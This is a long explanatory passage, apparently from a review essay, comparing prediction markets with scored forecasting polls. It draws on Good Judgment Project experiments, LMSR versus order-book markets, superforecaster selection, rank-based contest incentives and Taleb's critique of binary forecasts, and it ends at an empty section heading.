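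*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's argument something of a red herring. Supporters of markets argue that prices predict events well, and Manski did not offer a better way of combining what people know. That is a fair defence of using prices as forecasts, but it doesn't show whose beliefs a price reflects or whether the most skilled traders have the most influence on it.

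### Who pays for information

Grossman and Stiglitz concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot be perfectly informative when information costs money. If a price already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would profit from research. People would stop doing it, and the price would have no information to reflect.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders can pay to learn something about an asset's return or simply watch its price. Informed traders buy when the asset is cheap, which raises the price and reveals part of what they know. Random changes in supply stop the price from revealing all of it. As more traders pay for information, the advantage of having it shrinks, until those who pay are no better off than those who watch. Prices then remain wrong by just enough for informed traders to recover the cost of their research,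 which Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

Suppose $200 of research would show that an event has a 70% chance. If the price is 60 cents, a trader recovers the cost by buying 2,000 contracts before the price moves. If the price is already 69 cents, the trader needs 20,000. A small market may never have that many for sale, so the one-cent error could remain. When research is cheaper, smaller errors become worth correcting, and the price becomes more accurate.

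The money that pays for traders' research comes from less informed traders in an order book, and can come from the operator when the market uses an automated market maker.

In a prediction poll, the sponsor pays forecasters directly. This can be wasteful, since ten people who discover the same fact can all earn good scores for it, while in a market the first person to trade on it takes most of the profit. But a sponsor who wants to find skilled forecasters may be happy to pay for the duplication, because all ten get credit for being right. If a forecaster in a market looks at the price, agrees with it and does not trade, the market leaves no record of her skill.

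### Prizes for rank

Scoring rules reward honesty only if people care about their scores. Many forecasting contests reward rank instead, which can make exaggeration worthwhile. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two people competing for one prize on a single event. One believes the chance is 80% and the other 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score but, by her own estimate, makes her four times as likely to win the prize.

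Contestants do behave this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The Good Judgment Project rewarded rank too, with superforecaster status and a paid trip to a conference. The large number of questions probably limited the damage. A lucky gamble can win a contest on one event, but over a hundred events the gains and losses from exaggeration mostly cancel out, and accuracy counts for more.

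Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied a football forecasting contest with about 260 games a season and cash prizes for the top three players. The prizes created only a small incentive to exaggerate. Someone who copied market prices had the best chance of a prize by changing each one by only one percentage point. Yet about 40% of players gave forecasts of 0% or 100% for at least a tenth of their games. This hurt their results, and they made up only 5% of the contestants who finished in the top 5%.

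Markets are more vulnerable when traders compete for rank, because they can stake their whole account on one trade. If Hugh had his 10-point advantage on 100 questions in a row, he would typically multiply his money by about nine. A trader with no skill who stakes everything on one fairly priced 10-cent contract has a 10% chance of multiplying their money by ten. If 1,000 people did this on separate events, about 100 would finish ahead of Hugh. The other 900 or so would lose their savings if they were trading real money, but only their place on the leaderboard if it were play money.

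Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for choosing a winner from the forecasts and outcomes can always give people a strict reason to be honest. Their solution is a lottery that gives better scores better odds. In the example above, such a lottery could give the 80% forecaster a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and 58.5% if it does not. Reporting 80% then gives her the best overall chance of winning.

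A single lottery is only slightly better than a coin toss at picking the more accurate forecaster. For a contest with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a lottery on each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins the prize approaches 100%.

### Probabilities and payoffs

Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about rare events, has a more basic objection to judging people by their probabilities. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he tells of a trader who says the market will probably go up but bets that it will go down. The bet is consistent with the forecast if, for example, there is an 80% chance of a 1% rise and a 20% chance of a 10% fall, because the expected change is then a loss of 1.2%.

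A yes-or-no forecast leaves out the size of the event, which can matter more than its probability. One can estimate the expected harm from disasters above some threshold by multiplying the chance of crossing the threshold by the harm at that point. If harm follows a bell curve and the chance of crossing the threshold is 1%, the true figure is only about 15% higher than this estimate. Taleb shows that it can be far higher if harm is fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases dominate the total. It is about seven times the estimate if harm follows the pattern behind the "80/20" rule, under which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land.

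Taleb's example from finance is Morgan Stanley, which bet on a fall in US property before the 2008 crisis. It was right about the direction, but it lost billions because its bets would gain from a mild fall and lose from a severe one.

Taleb and Tetlock co-wrote a paper in 2013 on the difference between yes-or-no predictions and open-ended exposures, but later disagreed about its implications. In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used contests to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that superforecasting had never been meant to assess such risks. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and its question writers aimed for events with a chance of between 10% and 90%.

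Tetlock and colleagues argue that the two approaches complement each other. Policymakers must decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing a disaster, and better forecasters improve that trade-off. In a rough illustration based on tournament results, regular forecasters who catch half of the real threats also raise alarms on 31% of the harmless cases, compared with 16% for superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that preparing for some catastrophes and not others requires judging how likely each one is, even if nobody states a number.

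They concede that their methods should help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping. This matters because the tournament provides little evidence about events with a chance of 1% or less.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) deny that the approaches are complementary. They argue that under fat tails, a small error in an event's probability can correspond to an enormous error in its size, so being good at estimating one gives no information about how well someone estimates the other. They also ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any real decision.

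Taleb's objection has much less force for a contract that pays $1 or nothing, because the probability determines the contract's expected value and a buyer can lose no more than the price. Taleb accepts this. *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* lists elections and sports as suitable subjects for prediction markets, and revolutions and financial crashes as questionable ones. Taleb also agrees that people can learn to make good yes-or-no predictions when they get quick feedback.

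His argument still applies to people who use these contracts as insurance. A firm that would lose $1 million in a mild recession and $50 million in a severe one cannot protect itself with a contract that pays a fixed sum for any recession. A set of contracts with different thresholds would help, but no finite set covers a loss with no upper limit.

Payoffs also matter at extreme prices. Someone who buys "no" at 97 cents on events with a 4% chance wins 96 times out of 100 and still loses a cent a contract on average. Improvements in accuracy can also rank differently by Brier score than by trading profit. Correcting a forecast from 50% to 52% improves the expected Brier score by 0.0008, and correcting one from 1% to 2% improves it by only 0.0002. But a Kelly bettor trading at the uncorrected price would grow their wealth by 0.08% a bet in the first case and 0.39% in the second. A market can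 therefore pay well for accuracy about unlikely events, even though that accuracy has little effect on Brier scores and IARPA mostly avoided asking about such events.

Taleb and colleagues also ask why superforecasters are not rich if they are so good, and why the project does not forecast sports and elections, where skill is "bankable". Yet when Tetlock challenged them to publish the returns of Taleb's investment strategy, they answered that a single trading record proves little and can hide large risks. Superforecasters' bank balances are weak evidence for similar reasons. An accurate forecaster gets rich only if the price is wrong, the market is large enough to take big bets, and the forecaster stakes the right amounts. Prices on major elections and sports may contain few errors to exploit, and a superforecaster who agreed with those prices would earn no more than Gita.

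## Markets against scored polls among ordinary forecasters

In most comparisons of markets with polls, the traders and the poll respondents are different people. Football fans who bet may know more than fans who answer a survey, so a more accurate betting price doesn't prove that markets combine knowledge better. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010) found that betting markets were only slightly more accurate than opinion polls across thousands of American football games, but Dana and colleagues point out that it also compared different groups of people. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by randomly assigning its volunteers to markets or polls.

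### The 2017 experiment

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, published in 2017, reports the first large, long-running experiment of this kind. It covers more than 2,400 participants and 261 events from the tournament's second and third seasons. Some traded in continuous double auction (CDA) markets and were ranked by their earnings. Others gave probabilities in prediction polls, alone or in teams, and were ranked by their Brier scores. Atanasov told Penn Today that the comparison left out superforecasters, so it shows how the two systems perform with ordinary participants.

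Whether markets or polls were more accurate depended on how the researchers combined the poll forecasts. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the forecasts. But team polls beat the market when the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long-running questions. In the last few weeks before an answer was known, the two were about equally accurate.

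Accounts of the project seem to conflict. A passage that Kokotajlo quotes says prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, while the 2017 paper reports that ordinary teams beat markets. The 20% figure probably refers to team forecasts without the full formula, which may explain the difference.

A plain average of forecasts is a weak benchmark for judging a market because it gives outdated forecasts as much weight as recent ones, while traders can correct an outdated price as soon as they notice it.

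The full formula had its own advantage because the project had tuned it on earlier seasons. Mellers and Tetlock wrote in 2019 that they gradually got better at improving polls but that markets "proved stubbornly hard to improve", according to a contributor to the review by technicalities and colleagues, who quotes them in the discussion under it. The experiment therefore compared a fairly standard market with a poll that researchers had spent years refining. That is a fair test for a manager choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that trading is inherently worse at combining what people know.

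### What traders believed and what they paid

Even with random assignment, traders and poll participants see different information, since traders see prices and team members see their teammates' arguments. Dana and colleagues removed this difference by collecting a trade and a probability from the same person at the same moment. In the third season's CDA market, traders had to state the chance of the event before placing an order. The study covers 535 traders, who placed 46,168 orders on 113 yes-or-no questions. About 37,000 of those orders became trades.

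Nobody paid the traders for stating accurate beliefs, so they could have typed in anything. Most seem to have answered seriously, since only 16% of orders would have lost money on average if the trader's stated belief had been correct. These orders were more common when traders were closing a bet than opening one, and someone closing a winning bet may accept a slightly poor price to secure the gain.

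Among people who traded on at least 25 questions, those with more accurate beliefs tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.55 between accuracy and earnings. This is direct evidence that a market can reward good forecasting, but other causes, such as luck and the size and timing of bets, account for about 70% of the variation in earnings.

The table shows the accuracy of the market price and of the traders' stated beliefs, with each step of the formula added in turn.

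| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| Most recent 20%, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Most recent 20%, weighted and extremised | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the full belief forecast | 0.210 |

Discarding old beliefs and weighting people by accuracy each improved the score by a little over 0.03, and extremising added 0.007. Dana and colleagues gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1 based on past accuracy, then raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. They chose these settings using data from earlier seasons.

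The full belief forecast had a Brier score about 7% lower than the market price's, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is like always giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. The paper's text has 12% instead of 7%, which doesn't match its scores.

Averaging the market price with the belief forecast gave the same mean score as the belief forecast alone, but the combination beat the price more consistently, on 85% of the questions. Its lead over the price was statistically significant. So the traders collectively had information that their trading had not put into the price.

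Their stated beliefs were most useful early on, as these Brier scores show.

| Forecast | First half of a question | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.271 | 0.185 |
| Full belief forecast | 0.232 | 0.191 |
| Average of the two | 0.240 | 0.181 |

The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask also mattered. In the model that Dana and colleagues fitted, the price is the better guide for roughly the last three months of a question if that gap is close to zero, but for only about the last month and a half if it is 10 percentage points.

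Dana and colleagues tested two explanations for why prices were less accurate than traders' stated beliefs early on. The first was that traders dislike tying up money in distant questions, which would make prices badly calibrated. But the beliefs' early advantage came mostly from better discrimination. The second was that some informed traders couldn't find anyone to trade with, so prices didn't reflect what they knew. If that were true, including the beliefs attached to unmatched orders should have made the belief forecast more accurate, but it didn't.

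Another possibility is that the market gave too much influence to less accurate forecasters. The ten most active traders accounted for 44% of the shares in all orders, whereas the formula gave most weight to people whose stated beliefs had been accurate. The study did not test this directly, which it could have done by weighting beliefs according to money staked. But the large improvement from weighting by accuracy suggests that money had not yet moved to the best forecasters as efficiently as it would in theory.

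A market operator could get much of the benefit of adding traders' stated beliefs to the price without asking for a probability at every trade. Dana and colleagues simulated using beliefs only during the first 30 days of each question, which was less than a third of the days. This gave a combined score of 0.218 and about half of the full improvement over the price.

### A market that always quotes a price

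The 2017 experiment used order books, which work badly when there are few traders. Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) for this situation. Atanasov and colleagues tested his design in the third season, when the project randomly assigned 664 people to a continuous double auction (CDA) market and 679 to an LMSR market. It later expanded each market to 750 people.

The two markets were about equally busy. A typical question had 80 traders in the CDA market and 74 in the LMSR market, and both averaged around 300 orders per question. Across 147 questions, the LMSR market's Brier score was 0.211, 14% lower than the CDA market's 0.245. If the two designs were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

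A market's design can affect how far one trader moves the forecast, as an invented example shows. Suppose a question has just opened, the price is $20, and a trader reads news that raises the true chance to 40%. In the CDA market, the only offer might be for two contracts at $25. The trader buys them, and the market's forecast stops at 25%. In the project's LMSR market, the same trader could keep buying until the price reached $40. That would take about 245 contracts and cost about $7,200, less than the $10,000 each trader received at the start.

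The results broadly fit this explanation. On questions with many traders, the two designs scored similarly. The CDA market did worst relative to the LMSR on questions with fewer than 100 traders. But the correlation between the number of traders and the LMSR's advantage was only 0.17. Traders also chose their own questions, so those with few traders may have differed in other ways.

In the researchers' model, the LMSR's lead shrank from about 0.043 when a question opened to 0.009 when it closed. A thin order book can stay thin because traders who see few offers move to busier questions. An automated market maker prevents this by always offering to trade. But when the researchers measured time in days left rather than as a share of the question's life, the LMSR's lead stayed roughly constant.

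Part of the polls' apparent advantage in the 2017 result was probably due to the weakness of order books with few traders. The polls had their largest lead at the start of long questions, and the CDA market also lagged furthest behind the LMSR market when questions had just opened.

The fourth season provides a more direct test because the project replaced the order book with an LMSR. That season, 404 ordinary forecasters traded in the market and 430 took part in team polls, while superforecasters had a separate market and poll. The table shows how the ordinary groups did on 136 questions.

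| System | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Team polls, plain average | 0.228 |
| LMSR market | 0.215 |
| Team polls, full formula | 0.203 |

As in 2017, the full formula did best, followed by the market and then the plain average. But the formula's lead over the market was only 6%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Even that small lead depends on the scoring method. Some questions had ordered answers, such as a series of price ranges, and the project gave partial credit for putting probability on a range next to the right one. Without this credit, the market came out slightly ahead, at 0.24 to the polls' 0.25. Atanasov and colleagues reasonably describe the two systems as tied.

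This explanation relies on comparisons from two seasons, with different questions and partly different people. Scoring all three systems on the same questions would show more precisely how much the CDA market's design contributed to the polls' lead over it.

With real money, somebody would also have to cover the LMSR operator's losses. Large exchanges instead use order books, where professional market makers may keep popular contracts easy to trade. Rarely traded contracts on these exchanges could have the same problem as the CDA market.

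### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The difference between markets and polls also matters for the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The analysts traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on a classified US government network in 2010 and used points rather than money to avoid conflicts of interest. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020.

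Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the analysts' market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from late 2013 to mid-2014. The project's best method had a Brier score of 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the market's 0.23.

That method used other forecasters as well as superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Tetlock and Mellers's company, Good Judgment Inc, say they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. They acknowledge that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion.

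The 30% figure became widely known through a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius in November 2013. Ignatius wrote that top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read secret intercepts. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then, so the column can't have relied on the full comparison, and the column's source is still unclear.

Goldstein's two groups differed in several ways at once.

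| | Good Judgment Project's best method | Analysts' market |
|---|---|---|
| People | Volunteers, including superforecasters | Intelligence analysts who chose to trade |
| Information | Public | Public and classified |
| Forecasts | Stated probabilities | Trades |
| How they were combined | Weighted and extremised by formula | Market price |
| Rewards | Gift cards and rank | Points |

Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. Goldstein and colleagues suggested that analysts might trust secret information too much, that paying the volunteers might have helped, and that the formula might have been better than a market price. Their data can't show how much each of these contributed.

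The project also had a prediction market whose traders had no classified information. According to technicalities and colleagues, it did about as well as the analysts' market. Both markets used an LMSR, so the order-book problem doesn't explain their similar scores. Most of the difference between volunteers and analysts disappeared when they used the same kind of system.

This makes it unlikely that ordinary volunteers had much better judgement than the analysts. The formula and the superforecasters are more likely explanations. The superforecasters all worked in polls that season, so the project's market did not include them. Including them may also explain why the winning method's lead was so much larger than the 6% gap between ordinary team polls and an LMSR market a year later.

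The choice of scoring measure may have helped the polls too. Both sides' scores averaged daily accuracy, which can reward exaggeration on questions that may close early. Poll participants competed on a measure of this kind, and technicalities and colleagues note that traders in an LMSR market had no such incentive to exaggerate. Picking the best of about twenty methods after the event seems to have given the polls little extra advantage, since several others came within 2% of the winner.

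The analysts' market doesn't represent analysts in general, either, because its traders were volunteers from a much larger workforce. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (2019) points out that people who choose to trade may be more comfortable with numbers, and better at forecasting, than their colleagues. The paper raises this as an objection to evidence that the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. The same selection would make the project's win more impressive, since the traders it beat were probably better forecasters than the average analyst.

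The most useful experiment not yet run would put analysts in a poll and use the project's formula to combine their forecasts. Technicalities and colleagues expect this would close much of the gap. Until someone tries it, Goldstein's comparison is good evidence that a carefully weighted poll that includes superforecasters can beat a fairly small market. It provides little evidence about whether superforecasters have better judgement than analysts.

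### Play money and real money

Traders in the project's markets couldn't lose their own money, so a supporter of markets might dismiss the prices as the product of a game. With real money at stake, people may do more research, and those who know little may stay away.

Several studies have compared play-money and real-money markets, with mixed results. In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy on American football games. Technicalities and colleagues list two later comparisons. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found similar accuracy on sport, but real-money markets were more accurate on other subjects. Slamka and colleagues (2008) found similar accuracy on European football.

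That last result is the most relevant to the project, which asked about world affairs. Sports traders can produce good prices with little effort because they have plenty of free statistics and published odds. An obscure election takes more research, and people may be more willing to do it for money than for a place on a leaderboard.

A newer comparison covers subjects closer to the project's. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, analysed 1,141 questions from Hypermind, a play-money market that opened in 2014. About 70% of the questions were on elections and geopolitics. To compare Hypermind with the real-money exchanges, he used each market's price halfway through its run and adjusted the exchanges' results to match Hypermind's mix of topics.

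| Market | Brier score, adjusted for topic | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind (play money) | 0.24 | 1.8 points |
| Polymarket (real money) | 0.31 | 2.0 points |
| Kalshi (real money) | 0.30 | 1.6 points |

The Brier scores here use the 0 to 2 scale, so they are double the figures in the report. The calibration errors are in percentage points and come from much larger sets of contracts on the two exchanges.

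Hypermind, Polymarket and Kalshi covered different questions, in different years and over different periods, so Hypermind's better Brier score doesn't prove that it forecasts better. The exchanges' scores also come from only 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets. Servan-Schreiber, who is reporting on his own company's product, concludes only that the three are probably in the same range. Calibration is easier to compare across different questions, but good calibration alone doesn't show that a market's prices distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

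Hypermind's best traders share yearly prizes of a few thousand euros in proportion to their play-money profits, whereas profits in the Good Judgment Project affected only a trader's rank. Everyone on Hypermind starts with the same amount of play money and nobody can add more, so traders who forecast badly lose influence. Hypermind's results therefore suggest that a market can be accurate without traders risking their own money, but they don't rule out that rewards matter.

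Real money can also attract people who make prices less accurate. Dana and colleagues cite a 2008 study by P.C. Tetlock (not Philip Tetlock), which found that easily traded real-money markets drew in naive traders when news was arriving. Prices could then move further from what the contracts were worth.

None of these comparisons repeats the 2017 experiment with real stakes. Each market had different traders, and the comparisons are between markets rather than between a market and a weighted poll.

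Real stakes might not help much early in long questions, when polls did best, because traders could use their money elsewhere while they wait for the answer. Dana and colleagues cite Page and Clemen (2013), who found that when the answer is far off, traders avoid tying up money in expensive contracts on likely outcomes and prefer cheap bets on long shots. This pulls prices away from 0% and 100%, so a distant, nearly certain event can look less certain than it is.

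## Superforecasters in a market, and top traders in a poll

In the fourth season, superforecasters had their own market and team polls, and they answered the same 136 questions as the ordinary forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues used the results to test whether choosing people by their record improves a market as much as it improves a poll. They also used the third season to test whether the people who make the most money in a market are good at stating probabilities.

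### Four crowds on the same questions

Atanasov and colleagues call the superforecasters the elite crowd and everyone else the sub-elite crowd.

| | Market | Team polls |
|---|---|---|
| Elite crowd | 122 people | 139 people in 10 teams |
| Sub-elite crowd | 404 people | 430 people |

Both markets used the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Their traders worked alone, while poll participants could talk to their teammates. The elite crowds were less than a third the size of the others. Their small size could have hurt the elite market in particular, because a market with few traders may be slow to correct a wrong price.

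The project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to the two systems, but not superforecasters. People who were already superforecasters in the third season chose for themselves, and most stayed in the polls they knew. Those who had just qualified mostly stayed in the system where they had qualified.

| Where superforecasters had been in the third season | Joined the elite polls | Joined the elite market |
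|---|---|---|
| Elite polls | 85 | 22 |
| Ordinary team polls | 45 | 2 |
| Polls of people working alone | 4 | 16 |
| Markets | 0 | 82 |
| Not active that season | 5 | 0 |

Only 40 of the elite market's 122 traders came from polls, and the other two-thirds had therefore just earned their place by trading. The season is a good test of whether a market improves when it admits only people with strong records, but a weaker test of whether someone with excellent Brier scores can also trade, because the study did not compare the 40 with the other traders.

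### The effect of selection

The table shows the Brier scores of the four crowds. The poll scores use the project's full formula for weighting and extremising forecasts.

| | Sub-elite | Elite | Improvement from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% |
| Team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% |
| Polls' lead over the market | 6% | 10% | |

Some questions are much harder than others, so Atanasov and colleagues fitted a model that gives each question its own baseline. In this model, using an elite crowd lowers the Brier score by 0.045 (standard error 0.010), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 0.1% of the time. Using polls instead of a market lowers the score by 0.015 (standard error 0.010), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 13% of the time.

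The second result is a statistical tie, but it does not prove that the two systems are equally accurate. The 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of 0.035 for polls to a lead of 0.005 for markets, so the data are compatible with a substantial advantage for polls but at most a slight one for markets. Letting superforecasters choose their system may have helped the polls a little, since most stayed in one that suited them. Atanasov and colleagues doubt that this changed the overall result. They calculate that markets would have needed a swing of about 25% in relative scores to show a significant lead.

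Comparing the gains from selection in markets and in polls is more important for judging whether skill carries over. The elite crowd improved the market's score by 0.042, three times the standard error, so the evidence that selection helps in a market doesn't depend on the poll results. The estimated gain in polls was larger by 0.005, but the standard error of that difference is 0.019, so selection could plausibly help markets quite a bit less or more than polls.

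The crowds differed in experience as well as selection. About 62% of the sub-elite forecasters were new to the project that season, whereas every superforecaster had at least one season's practice. Superforecasters also put in more effort. A manager could expect the gain of 0.045 from bringing together people who are skilled, experienced and keen, but we can't tell from the study how much of it comes from skill alone.

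The elite crowd mattered more than the formula used to combine its forecasts. A plain average of the elite polls scored 0.166, much better than the full formula's 0.203 with ordinary teams. When Atanasov and colleagues kept only two of the ten elite teams, or about 24 to 28 people, the plain average still scored 0.176. They couldn't run the same test on the market, because traders react to one another's prices and would have behaved differently in a smaller group.

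Hanson worried that an elite-only market would reward good information too little, but that concern did not apply here because the automated market maker funded the rewards in play money.

### Better discrimination and cautious prices

This table splits the Brier scores into their parts to show where the elite crowds gained. Its scores are slightly higher than those above because near misses get no partial credit.

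| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-elite market | 0.011 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Elite market | 0.021 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Sub-elite polls | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Elite polls | 0.009 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

All of the elite crowds' advantage came from discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't. The ordinary crowds were already well calibrated, so adjusting their probabilities would have helped little.

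The same pattern appears among individuals. Atanasov reports in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that, among 515 people who forecast alone, accuracy on one set of questions correlated more strongly with discrimination on another set (0.57) than with calibration (0.36). Most of these forecasters were fairly well calibrated, so calibration did less to distinguish the best ones.

The elite market had the largest calibration error of the four crowds, and its prices were too close to $50. Atanasov and colleagues applied the extremising formula from the elite polls, with a = 1.32, to the market's prices, which would have corrected much of the problem. The formula turns a price of $70 into a forecast of about 75%.

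| Forecast from the elite crowd | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price, unchanged | 0.173 |
| Market price, extremised with a = 1.32 | 0.161 |
| Market price, extremised with the best value in hindsight (a = 1.75) | 0.158 |
| Team polls, full formula | 0.156 |

The correction removed about 70% of the polls' lead. The test is fair because 1.32 was also the best value for LMSR prices in the third season, so a manager could have chosen it in advance. The traders evidently knew nearly as much as the elite poll teams, but their prices understated what they knew.

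One likely cause is a shortage of play money. At the project's settings, moving the price of a new question from $50 to $90 costs about $40,200, the combined starting balance of four traders. The elite traders started with $1.22 million in total, compared with about $4 million in the ordinary market, and had to spread it over the same questions. They got money back as questions resolved, but may still have been unable to push prices as far as they wanted. Atanasov and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that a lower b, the constant that controls how far each purchase moves the price, would have allowed larger price movements.

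### Moving top traders into polls

The third season provides the reverse test, because all the superforecasters worked in elite polls, including some who had qualified through their market earnings. Atanasov and colleagues expected these former traders to do worse than those who had qualified through their Brier scores, because a trader can succeed through skills that don't help in a poll.

Of the 126 superforecasters, 49 were returning from the previous season's elite polls and 5 came from other groups. The remaining 72 were new.

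| Where superforecasters had been in the second season | People | Average Brier score in the third season |
|---|---|---|
| Polls of people working alone | 25 | 0.196 |
| Ordinary team polls | 26 | 0.193 |
| Markets | 21 | 0.191 |
| Elite polls | 49 | 0.171 |

The former traders did as well as the other newcomers, and this also held on the final leaderboard and on a measure that adjusts for question difficulty. Only the returning superforecasters were significantly better, and they had already spent a season in elite teams.

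This is encouraging evidence that high earnings can identify good forecasters, but it rests on only 21 traders. The 95% range for their score, relative to people who had previously forecast alone in polls, runs from 0.023 better to 0.013 worse. That range is wider than the returning superforecasters' lead of 0.025.

Working in elite teams may also have masked differences between the newcomers, since a weaker forecaster could improve by listening to able teammates. The project didn't put average traders into elite teams as well, so we can't tell how much selecting traders by their earnings mattered. The result shows that top traders can become good members of a forecasting team, but not exactly how good they were when they arrived.

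### How well one season's ranking predicts the next

Picking a good top group is easier than ranking everyone correctly. To test the full rankings, Atanasov and colleagues looked at ordinary forecasters who stayed in a market or in polls for two seasons in a row. They ranked traders by earnings and poll participants by Brier score, then measured test-retest reliability, the correlation between people's ranks in one season and the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first season's ranks perfectly predicted the second's.

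| Seasons compared | Market earnings | Poll scores |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Third and fourth | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Both combined | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The combined figures cover 591 traders and 549 poll participants. All these correlations are clearly above zero, so earnings do help predict the following year's results. But a trader who finishes ahead of 90% of the others can expect to finish ahead of only about 58% the following year. The equivalent figure for a poll participant is about 65%.

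Even the poll figure is well below the year-to-year correlation of 0.65 that Kokotajlo reports. One reason is that this analysis leaves out everyone who became a superforecaster, and removing the most consistent performers lowers the correlation. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and differences in scoring and in the seasons covered may also contribute. Atanasov reports a correlation of 0.74 between people's scores on two random halves of their questions, so rankings are much more stable across questions than from one season to the next.

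Two weaknesses in the comparison between markets and polls would tend to make earnings look less reliable, relative to poll scores, than they really are. The project changed its market design over these seasons, from order books to automated market makers, so some traders had to adapt to a different kind of market. Some poll participants also worked in teams, and a person who stayed in a strong team could keep a high rank partly because of her teammates, while traders had no such help.

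### How one bet can decide a season

Earnings are also less reliable than poll scores because one large bet can outweigh the rest of a trader's season, while a poll score is an average over more than a hundred questions.

Suppose Lou and Mia trade in the project's LMSR market, each with $10,000. Lou finds a contract priced at $10 on an event that has a true 10% chance of happening, and spends all his money on it. His purchase drives the price up to about $40, and he gets about 444 contracts. He has a 90% chance of losing everything and a 10% chance of finishing with about $44,000.

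Mia looks for mispriced contracts instead. When a contract costs $50 and the true chance is 60%, she buys until the price reaches $60, which earns her about $500 on average. She would need to find around 68 such contracts to match what Lou makes if he wins.

If 80 of the 404 ordinary traders gambled as Lou did, each on a separate event, about eight would win, enough to fill the top 2%. In a poll, Lou's biggest possible gamble would be to forecast 100% instead of 10%. If the event happened, this would improve his average score over 136 questions by only about 0.012.

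The top earners did so well when they moved to polls that probably few traders had gone as far as Lou. The traders who qualified from the second season had also used an order book, where anyone making a huge bet must find people willing to take the other side. But less extreme versions of the same problem are common. Atanasov observed in Scientific American that traders often misjudge when to bet heavily, which suggests that even people with good forecasts can have erratic earnings.

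### Why a noisy ranking can still pick a good group

The top traders were good forecasters even though the overall earnings rankings were unreliable. A simple model shows how both can be true. It assumes that each person's result in a season is a mixture of lasting skill and luck, and that both follow a bell curve. The correlation between skill and one season's result is then the square root of the test-retest reliability, which is about 0.45 for market earnings and 0.62 for poll scores.

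People in the top 2% of a bell curve average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 2% of earners should average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in skill (0.45 × 2.4), and the top 2% in polls about 1.5. Choosing only people from the very top compensates for much of the noise. Luck largely determines who finishes ahead of whom in the middle of the ranking, where skill differs little.

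The model assumes that the lasting part of a trader's earnings is forecasting skill. If some of it comes from clever trading, earnings are a poorer guide to forecasting than these figures suggest. Dana and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between traders' earnings and the accuracy of their stated beliefs, which is somewhat reassuring.

The model also implies that polls should select a group about 0.4 standard deviations more skilled than the group markets select. The reverse test showed no such difference, but with only 21 former traders it could easily have missed one. Even if a group is good on average, some of its members may not be, so an employer who hires only the trader at the top of the leaderboard takes a much bigger risk than one who recruits twenty top traders.

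Atanasov and colleagues similarly suggest that a manager with a satisfactory market may as well keep it, but that someone starting a new project who wants to identify accurate individuals may do better with a poll.

### Accuracy and contribution

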